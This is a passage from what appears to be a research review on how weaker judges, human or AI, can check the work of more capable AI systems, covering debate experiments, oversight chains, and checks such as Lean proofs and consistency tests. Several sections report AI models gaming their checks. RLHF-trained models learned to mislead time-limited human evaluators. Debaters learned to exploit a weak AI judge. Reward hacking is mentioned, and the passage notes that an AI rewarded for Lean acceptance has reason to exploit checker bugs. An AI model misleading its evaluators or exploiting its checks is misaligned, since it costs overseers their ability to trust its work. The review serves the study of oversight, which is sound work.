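The models then played four games in which an overseer faced an opponent. In the first, the overseer judged a debate. In the second, it inspected a program for a backdoor, hidden code that makes the program misbehave on a particular input. The third was the party game Mafia, where players try to identify a secret enemy among them, and the fourth was a role-play about an AI trying to escape from a company. Engels and colleagues used the results to rate each model separately in each role, then fitted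 lines showing how those ratings rose with general ability.

They used the lines to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Each added step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail. If three steps each had a 90% chance of success, all three would succeed only 73% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success across a total gap of 400 points was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The chances generally fell further as the gap grew.

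Debate's lead is misleading because a judge guessing at random would choose the right side 50% of the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. At a gap of 400 points, oversight by debate was hardly better than guessing.

These figures come from the fitted lines, not from actual chains of models. In the backdoor games that the models played, even the strongest attackers did not clearly beat the weakest overseers more than half the time, so the estimate of 10% presumably depends on extending the lines to stronger models. One result from the debates was more hopeful. On questions about common misconceptions, stronger debaters were no better at defeating a judge, but stronger judges were better at choosing the right side. Weaker chess players were likewise less able to tell from a few answers which adviser was the master.

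### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let both debaters choose their positions, whereas Kenton and colleagues had forced at least one to defend an assigned answer. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree. Each made two speeches, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The main comparison was with consultancy, where the judge heard only from the proposer. The judge could see the problem and the solution in both cases, so the critic could not help merely by revealing hidden text.

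The problems were 976 programming exercises, checked by running test cases, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Many of the proposed solutions were correct, so plain accuracy would have flattered a judge who accepted everything. Elasky and colleagues instead used a score called macro-F1. For wrong solutions, F1 combines the judge's detection rate with precision, the share of the rejected solutions that really were wrong:

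F1 = 2 × detection rate × precision / (detection rate + precision)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wrong and correct solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all of them, the judge is 70% accurate. But its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models:

| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by proposer alone | Solved by judge alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in macro-F1 points |
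|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped three of the five judges. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the team simplified the judge's instructions, but it was still significant. In the three successful pairs, the judges' detection rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, and false alarms changed little.

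The size of the skill gap does not explain the failures. Debate helped in the two pairs with the largest gaps between proposer and judge, and in one of two pairs whose gaps were small and nearly identical. Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic wrote instead of just summarising it. In the samples of judges' explanations that the team read, the successful judges nearly always did their own checking. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

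The experiment also bears on whether checking is easier than doing. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but when they judged solutions instead, they were right 76% to 91% of the time. A model that accepted all its own solutions would be right only as often as it solved the problems, so the models were doing some checking. However, they judged better than they solved in all five pairs, including the two where debate failed. Being better at checking than at solving doesn't make a critic useful to a judge that already checks equally well.

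Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later speeches changed few verdicts. On the programming exercises, a second consultant did not help as much as a critic. This supports Leike's remedy of having another AI point out possible faults for the judge to check.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is also limited evidence about trust. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within about three points of the critic's, so the judge had mostly gained the critic's ability to spot errors, which is useful if the critic is honest. Neither model was told to deceive, unlike two of the three advisers in Deception Chess, and a deceptive critic could simply agree with a bad solution.

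AI judges have also struggled with longer pieces of research. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether models could identify faults in the work of AI research agents. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, had a detection accuracy of 54.5% for faults in the agents' tool use and 47.5% for faults in their reports. Like AI reviewers of papers, the judges found some kinds of fault much more easily than others.

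### People as judges

Experiments with human judges are smaller but more relevant to people who rely on AI. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate debates about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and recorded 507 decisions by non-experts. Each person answered before and after reading the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

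The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the group began below 50% and would have improved to about 50% if people had forgotten their first answers and guessed. Their final accuracy was only 7.6 points above 50%. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, giving some more weight than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gained less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Both already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19, debate improved accuracy by 6.9% and consultancy reduced it by 1.3%. AI models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged the debates more accurately than the people did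 (78.5% compared with 70.1%).

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried a more realistic arrangement, in which judges knew which answer the AI favoured and that it was usually right. In the first of two studies, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which got 75% of them right on its own. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. Reading them helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but made no difference overall.

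In the second study, people could research GPT-4's answers online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones. Peer reviewers show a similar bias when they find fewer errors in a paper with a positive result.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had done better than either the people or the AI alone. On factual questions, those who had exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded largely by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answer to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the AI does not, and it gives them no way to spot the AI's mistakes on the other questions.

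### Training against the judge

In the examples so far, the AI's persuasiveness was a by-product of its general ability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, could strengthen it directly. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If raters miss certain kinds of mistakes, the first model may learn to make them.

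Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. An AI judge, trained either on ratings of similar arguments or on the general preferences of chatbot users, rewarded the question-answering model. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that people check programs with simple tests.

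People then judged the models' work before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each question about a passage of several thousand words, and ten minutes for each program. The skill gap came mostly from these time limits.

| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate before and after training | Share of wrong answers accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
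| Reading, general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models more convincing but not noticeably more accurate. The reading model invented more plausible statistics and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, even when it failed many tests in the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not being lazy. Similarly, Stapel knew what his judges were looking for and invented data to match his colleagues' predictions.

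However, later work casts doubt on the reading experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each passage to a few hundred words during training. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The AI judge that supplied the rewards did not see the passage, so the model could only learn to give answers that sounded right.

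They repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so their other changes also mattered. They did not repeat the tests on people. Wen's group replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also lack time to check everything.

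The results are still evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but not that ordinary training produces such a model. The flawed set-up may better represent training on problems that neither the model nor its judge can solve. The programming result is also less affected by the flaw, because training had cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions.

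Other research is consistent with Wen's original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers rated perfect to more than 80%. In a test based on a marketplace, the training also led to more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements.

Debate might make training safer, because an opponent can expose a misleading answer before it earns a reward. Carro and colleagues describe two attempts from 2026 to train models this way. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, the debaters became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking, where a model earns rewards without doing the task properly, than a standard method using AI feedback.

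### Ranking the strongest systems

When an AI designs a lesson or surveys a field of research, there is rarely an answer key, so the judge has to decide which of several acceptable attempts is best. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for AI systems that make teaching videos for a particular kind of student. A Gemini model scored the work of 77 teams from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and suitability for the student. The ten best systems went on to a second stage, where 59 people compared pairs of videos.

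The AI judge clearly separated a group of weak systems from the rest, but its ranking of the strongest systems did not match people's preferences. Similarly, reviewers' scores at the NeurIPS conference predicted citations among rejected papers but hardly at all among accepted ones.

The same objections apply. The AI judge gave the top systems nearly identical scores, so tiny differences decided their order. The crowd's ranking used 246 comparisons, or about five for each possible pair of systems.

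How good an AI judge looks also depends on whose opinion counts as correct. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares an AI judge's marks for 1,600 summaries of news articles with marks from three experts and five crowdworkers. The AI's marks had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' marks, depending on the quality judged, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts agreed with the crowdworkers no better than the AI did.

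For *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared anonymous drafts of literature reviews on topics they knew. AI drafts won only 208 of 904 decisive contests against human ones, or 23%. Standard AI judges' rankings correlated only weakly to moderately with the researchers', at about 0.47. The AI judges did worst at assessing how well a review organised its field and whether it suggested worthwhile research. Calibrating an AI judge with the researchers' past choices raised the correlation to about 0.78, roughly how well the researchers agreed with one another.

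AI judges sometimes pick the best system. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 doctors compare answers that a specialised tool and three general models gave to medical questions. The three general models then judged the answers too. They generally agreed with the doctors that the specialised tool was best, but not about the order of the others.

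Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.467 on average, so it ordered roughly 73% of pairs as the doctors did. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.267. GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers much more highly than the doctors did, scored −0.200. Combining the three models gave −0.067, worse than Gemini or Claude alone. The specialised tool had won by a wide margin, which probably made it easier to recognise as the best. Conference committees also seem to be better at choosing a single best paper than at scoring the rest.

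## How have experts checked AI results beyond their own reach?

When experts and crowds disagree about which AI system is best, nobody can settle it without an answer key. But some results allow a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, even if the producer is far more able than the judge. Mathematicians developed the strictest of these checks before AI could prove important theorems, because referees had exhausted themselves checking a human proof.

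### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), their proof consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code, which did calculations far too long for a person to do.

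The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. They were specialists who could follow the strategy, but nobody could check every calculation by hand. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) recounts that the full proof did not appear in print until 2006.

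In January 2003 Hales announced a project to write a formal proof, which spells out every logical step down to the axioms of mathematics so that a computer can check it. The team finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the proof took about 20 person-years of work and runs to about 500,000 lines. An ordinary computer can check the main argument in about five hours, but the hardest calculations took thousands of hours of computing time.

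The theorem was true, as the referees had thought, but the team also found mistakes in the original text. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* lists and corrects them. In four years, the twelve specialist referees had reached the right verdict but missed some of the mistakes.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's programming language, and a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof, so the skill gap does not matter for this part of the judgment.

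AI has also made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It had 13 million lines, 26 times as many as the Kepler proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

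for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as meaningful but reject any attempted proof, so this slip would probably come to light. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

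An expert can spot such a slip in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The best evidence for the definitions is that the proof works, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

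The Lean code may also prove less than the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "Lean" next to the title might have assumed it did.

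Somebody must also run the check. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer to examine the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and he had seen the code pass.

Lean's kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug that allowed any statement to be proved, including false ones. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short example three days later, and Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after his report, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

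A second, independently written checker did not have the same bug. However, Lean (2026) warns in its release notes that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in the second checker, as Kumar had shown. Honest authors are very unlikely to do this by accident. But an AI rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof has a reason to find such bugs, just as a chatbot can learn to exploit its human raters' mistakes.

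### Proofs that passed Lean

A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, such as a cube. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether someone walking along the edges could always get from one corner to any other in at most n − d steps, where n is the number of flat sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so n − d is three, and its opposite corners are three steps apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample, but it required only slightly more than n − d steps. Mathematicians then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, is always enough.

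On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, with a formal version that the proof checker Lean had accepted. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes how he and others had tried to settle the question in a large online collaboration in 2010. Huiberts works on this kind of problem, but in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* she says that she has not read the proof and believes the result because Lean accepted it. She also had to trust that the formal statement matched the conjecture.

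Her expertise was more useful for explaining what the result means. The conjecture matters because of the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under many constraints. The textbook form of the method moves from corner to corner of a polytope, and because the conjecture is false, no textbook version can be fast in every case. Huiberts thinks this has little practical importance, because the software people use does not follow the textbook, and she and her colleagues had already proved that one common modification is fast. According to an AI she consulted, the smallest shape in the new proof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions.

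Lean can also certify a proof that nobody understands. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Aaronson (2026) quotes her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse*. She said the paper read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", cited irrelevant work, and was impossible to follow without an AI's help. She asked a model to reconstruct one of the paper's central claims, and it did so by combining passages from all over the paper. Aaronson, who is married to her, wrote that apparently nobody yet understood almost any of OpenAI's proofs.

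An ordinary referee might have sent the paper back as unreadable, even though the proof was correct. Lean's check does not depend on how well the authors write. But it doesn't show why the theorem is true, and Moshkovitz still suspected that a more natural proof existed.

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both come with Lean proofs, which he considers far stricter than a journal's usual checks. Since Lean had already checked the reasoning in each, the second release mainly helps confirm that the problem was stated correctly. Two teams are less likely than one to have misstated it, provided that they wrote their formal statements separately.

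In early December OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that at least one shape has the same topology as the standard sphere but a different smooth structure (a different notion of what counts as smooth). One such shape is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many, but Lean didn't check that.

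### Proofs that people checked

Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Before its large releases, OpenAI announced an AI result on this question. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were about the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI says outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. They could not have relied on the model's reputation, because no AI had much of one yet. Their paper also lets other readers check the argument themselves.

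People also checked a new method for finding minimum spanning trees. If a company wants to connect towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. Computer scientists had long wanted a method that doesn't rely on random choices and takes time proportional to the number of links. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

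Only a proof can establish that the method works on every network in time proportional to the network's size, so somebody had to follow the argument. Checking a single answer is easy, because a fast test for whether a given tree is the cheapest has existed for decades, but no number of correct answers would prove that the method always works. Timing could not distinguish it from the best earlier method, which took slightly more than proportional time, by a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds about 4 for any network that could physically exist.

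Simplifying the argument was probably a good test of it, because a reader can accept a step without understanding it but has to know what the step does before replacing it with a shorter one. Other researchers can also now read the simpler version. Until they do, they are relying on three people to check a result that would make those people's reputations. Errors do survive this kind of reading, as mathematicians learned from Kempe's map-colouring proof. By November, mathematicians had found a sign error that led to the retraction of three of the OpenAI papers, none of which had Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) records OpenAI's earlier warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

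### Answers that are easy to reproduce

Some results are so easy to check that the person who reports them needs no credibility. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so no two inputs give the same output.

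Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the mathematician Levent Alpöge published in a single social media post. Mathematicians had looked for such a map for decades, but a student who knows calculus can check it by calculating the determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and confirming that the map sends different points to the same place.

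A puzzle in cryptography was solved in a similar way. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects internet traffic, depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. An NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people spent years guessing phrases.

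Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* announced in October 2026 that an internal model had worked out where the ECDSA curve seeds came from in under half an hour. They had come from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. Anyone can do the same by starting the generator at the right value and comparing its output with the published seeds.

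A match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Each seed has 160 bits, so if the clock could start the generator in 2³² ways, the chance that any of them would produce a given seed by accident is about 2³²/2¹⁶⁰, or one in 2¹²⁸. Nobody therefore has to trust the model or Anthropic about where the seeds came from. The match makes a backdoor much less plausible, but it does not prove that the curves are secure, and it cannot show whether the NSA discarded other seeds first.

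### Correct proofs with uncertain consequences

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography needed two kinds of check. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and in hundreds of dimensions it is very hard to find the point closest to a given location. Cryptographers use this difficulty to build codes that even a quantum computer should not be able to break. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, and one gives a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra structure. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that Lean had checked the proofs.

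A bank or government mostly wants to know whether its own codes are still safe, and the proofs do not settle that. The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n = 1,024, an attack that takes n raised to the power log₂ n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for one that takes 2ⁿ steps. Even 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be far too many for any computer. Whether an attack matters also depends on whether it applies to the lattices that real systems use.

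A panel of cryptographers found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) that the attack does not break the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, the agency that issues the standards, said a few days later that it remained confident in them.

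A bank that accepts this advice is relying on Lean to check the theorems and on people to judge their importance. The panel can compare the attack with the published standards, which is a fairly concrete task. Its forecast is harder to check because nobody knows how far AI will improve the attack. The panel members are also predicting the progress of an AI that has just found something their own field had missed.

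### An enzyme with no known function

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Other researchers can look up the DNA sequences and judge the resemblance, but somebody has to make the enzymes and test them in a laboratory to learn what they do. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that their function was still unknown in early October.

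The discovery's novelty was also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

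The overlap between the two searches is evidence for the finding only if they were independent, because then two groups reached it separately. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's records of how its staff directed the agents, so they have to take the company's word. In mathematics, independence would affect who gets credit for a theorem but not how certain the theorem is.

### Move 37 and the blind spots of Go programs

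In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone so far from the edge that professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move about one time in 10,000, as Cade Metz reported in *Wired*. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, was also puzzled at first, but came to think the move beautiful.

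AlphaGo won the game, and the stone turned out to be useful in fighting that began much later. Winning one game is weak evidence about one move, since a strong player can win despite a mistake. But professionals could study the rest of the game, and they tried similar moves in later years. They changed their minds because they could see the consequences. A judge who had to approve or reject the move before AlphaGo played it, as an editor does with a surprising paper, might well have rejected it.

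Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that even superhuman Go programs can't always be trusted, although after AlphaGo people had good reason to defer to them even when a move looked wrong. They trained a program to defeat KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but generally played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

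The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A decent human player would have noticed the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

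KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was accurate, but none of those opponents had steered the game into such positions. The team found the fault by training a program to look for one. They also had unusually good ground truth, because the rules of Go determine who has won and people can count the result without understanding KataGo's reasoning.

### Catching contradictions

Researchers can sometimes find an AI's mistakes without knowing the correct answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, relies on the fact that two contradictory answers cannot both be right. The experimenter looks for questions whose answers must be related in a known way, then tests whether the AI's answers fit that relationship.

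Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, by checking whether its evaluations were consistent. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, its mirror image is just as good for each player, so the engine should give both positions the same evaluation. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change who is winning. A beginner can apply these rules without being able to evaluate the positions. The engine was usually consistent, but the researchers found that it sometimes gave sharply different evaluations to equivalent positions.

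A contradiction also shows the minimum size of the mistake. Suppose the engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and 30% in its mirror image. If the true chance in both is *p*, the two errors are |0.7 − *p*| and |0.3 − *p*|. They add up to at least 0.4, so at least one is 0.2 or more. The judge therefore knows that the engine is wrong by at least 20 percentage points in one of the positions, without knowing which evaluation is worse or who is winning.

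The same method works where nobody knows the right answers yet. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records for a series of future years. A record can only improve or stay the same, but some of the forecasts got worse and then better again. They also tested AI systems that made bail decisions, and found cases in which adding a crime to a defendant's criminal record changed the decision from detention to release.

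Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. An engine that rated every position as even would never contradict itself, and the students who solved every card puzzle by the same wrong method were consistent. The tests also cover only the questions somebody thinks to ask. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances collapsed when its ring of stones was about to be captured, contradicting the high estimate it gave a few moves earlier, but an opponent first had to lead it into that position.

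## How far do the human records carry over to superhuman AI?

A Lean proof or a finished game of Go can show whether a far more able producer was right. Much of the work that people want from superhuman AI, including research on whether the next AI is safe, offers no check like that. To guess how well people would judge it, we have to look at how judges have done elsewhere, often under very different conditions:

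| Record | Skill gap | Ground truth | Does the producer try to mislead? | Judge's time and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in papers | Small, seldom measured | The planted errors | No | About two hours with the paper, in the BMJ trial |
| Scientific fraud | Small, though the fraudster may claim unusual skill | Only after an investigation | Yes | The paper, rarely the raw data |
| Forecasts of replication | None to moderate | The new study's result, which is noisy | Rarely | A summary or the paper, sometimes group discussion |
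| Choice of the best papers | Small | None, though citations are a rough substitute | Rarely | The same as for other peer review |
| Advice in chess | About 850 Elo points in the Lebanese experiment | An engine's evaluation | In some experiments | Minutes to hours, usually without an engine |
| Weaker judges of AI models | Small to moderate | An answer key | Often, because the experimenter assigns it a wrong answer | Minutes, sometimes with a second AI's criticism |
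| Lean-checked proofs | Can be very large | The kernel's check of the formal proof | Rarely so far | Up to thousands of hours of computing |
| A superhuman AI's safety research | Large and growing | Often none | Unknown, and training may encourage it | Whatever the developer will pay for, with help from other AIs |

No human record resembles the bottom row in every column. Chess has a wide skill gap, but an engine can show the judge afterwards who was right. Planted-error trials show how reviewers handle honest mistakes by people about as able as they are. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite the weakness of human review as a reason to compare AI reviewers with real human reviewers rather than with an ideal. That standard is sensible for ordinary science, but it doesn't settle whether people would judge superhuman work better or worse than they judge one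 another's.

### Could people do better than peer reviewers?

Peer reviewers are volunteers, and Gusev and Bernal Neira note that a careful review takes an expert several hours. Hullman (2026) writes in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that reviewers lack the time or incentives to examine a submission fully. A company deciding whether to trust a new AI could pay its judges well and give them months.

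More time would probably help judges, but paying them does not give them knowledge they lack. Cash prizes did not help Dunning's participants recognise a perfect test. Choosing better-qualified judges may help more. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found little evidence that training reviewers helps, but in two trials, both at one journal, adding a reviewer with statistical expertise improved the final papers. None of the studies gave skilled judges weeks of paid time, so nobody knows how much better they would have done.

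Reviewers also seldom have the data or code behind a paper. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on mistakes in published statistics, argues that this prevents reviewers from checking the most important parts of an analysis. John Carlisle's screening of medical trials gives this some support, because he found false data far more often when he had each patient's records. An AI developer could give its judges far more than a journal does, because it can record every command its agents run and repeat their experiments.

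Someone still has to read all the work that AI produces. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of AI agents work on topics in optimisation and physical science for a few weeks, and estimated that a full review of the output would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Before any person looked at the work, other agents had caught every mistake the researchers knew of. But nobody reviewed the same material independently, so the researchers could not tell what the agents had missed.

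Ma blames some of this burden on the way researchers write. An author works out an argument once, but every reviewer has to reconstruct it from the prose. Ma proposes that authors also supply a "blueprint", a diagram linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that reviewers can check one piece at a time. Large Lean projects already divide proofs this way, and people who are not expert mathematicians can contribute. The method might therefore narrow the skill gap as well as save time. However, Ma has built only a prototype, and a judge could approve every piece without noticing that one is missing.

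People can also question an AI at length, which reviewers seldom do with an author. The experiments with AI advisers suggest that a critic would help more than a longer conversation. People gained from debate but not from consultancy, and longer exchanges with an AI were associated with worse answers to factual questions, though harder questions may have led to longer exchanges.

Most of the human judges also worked without the AI critics that Leike recommends in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested how good such critics are. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, some written by human reviewers and the rest by AI models.

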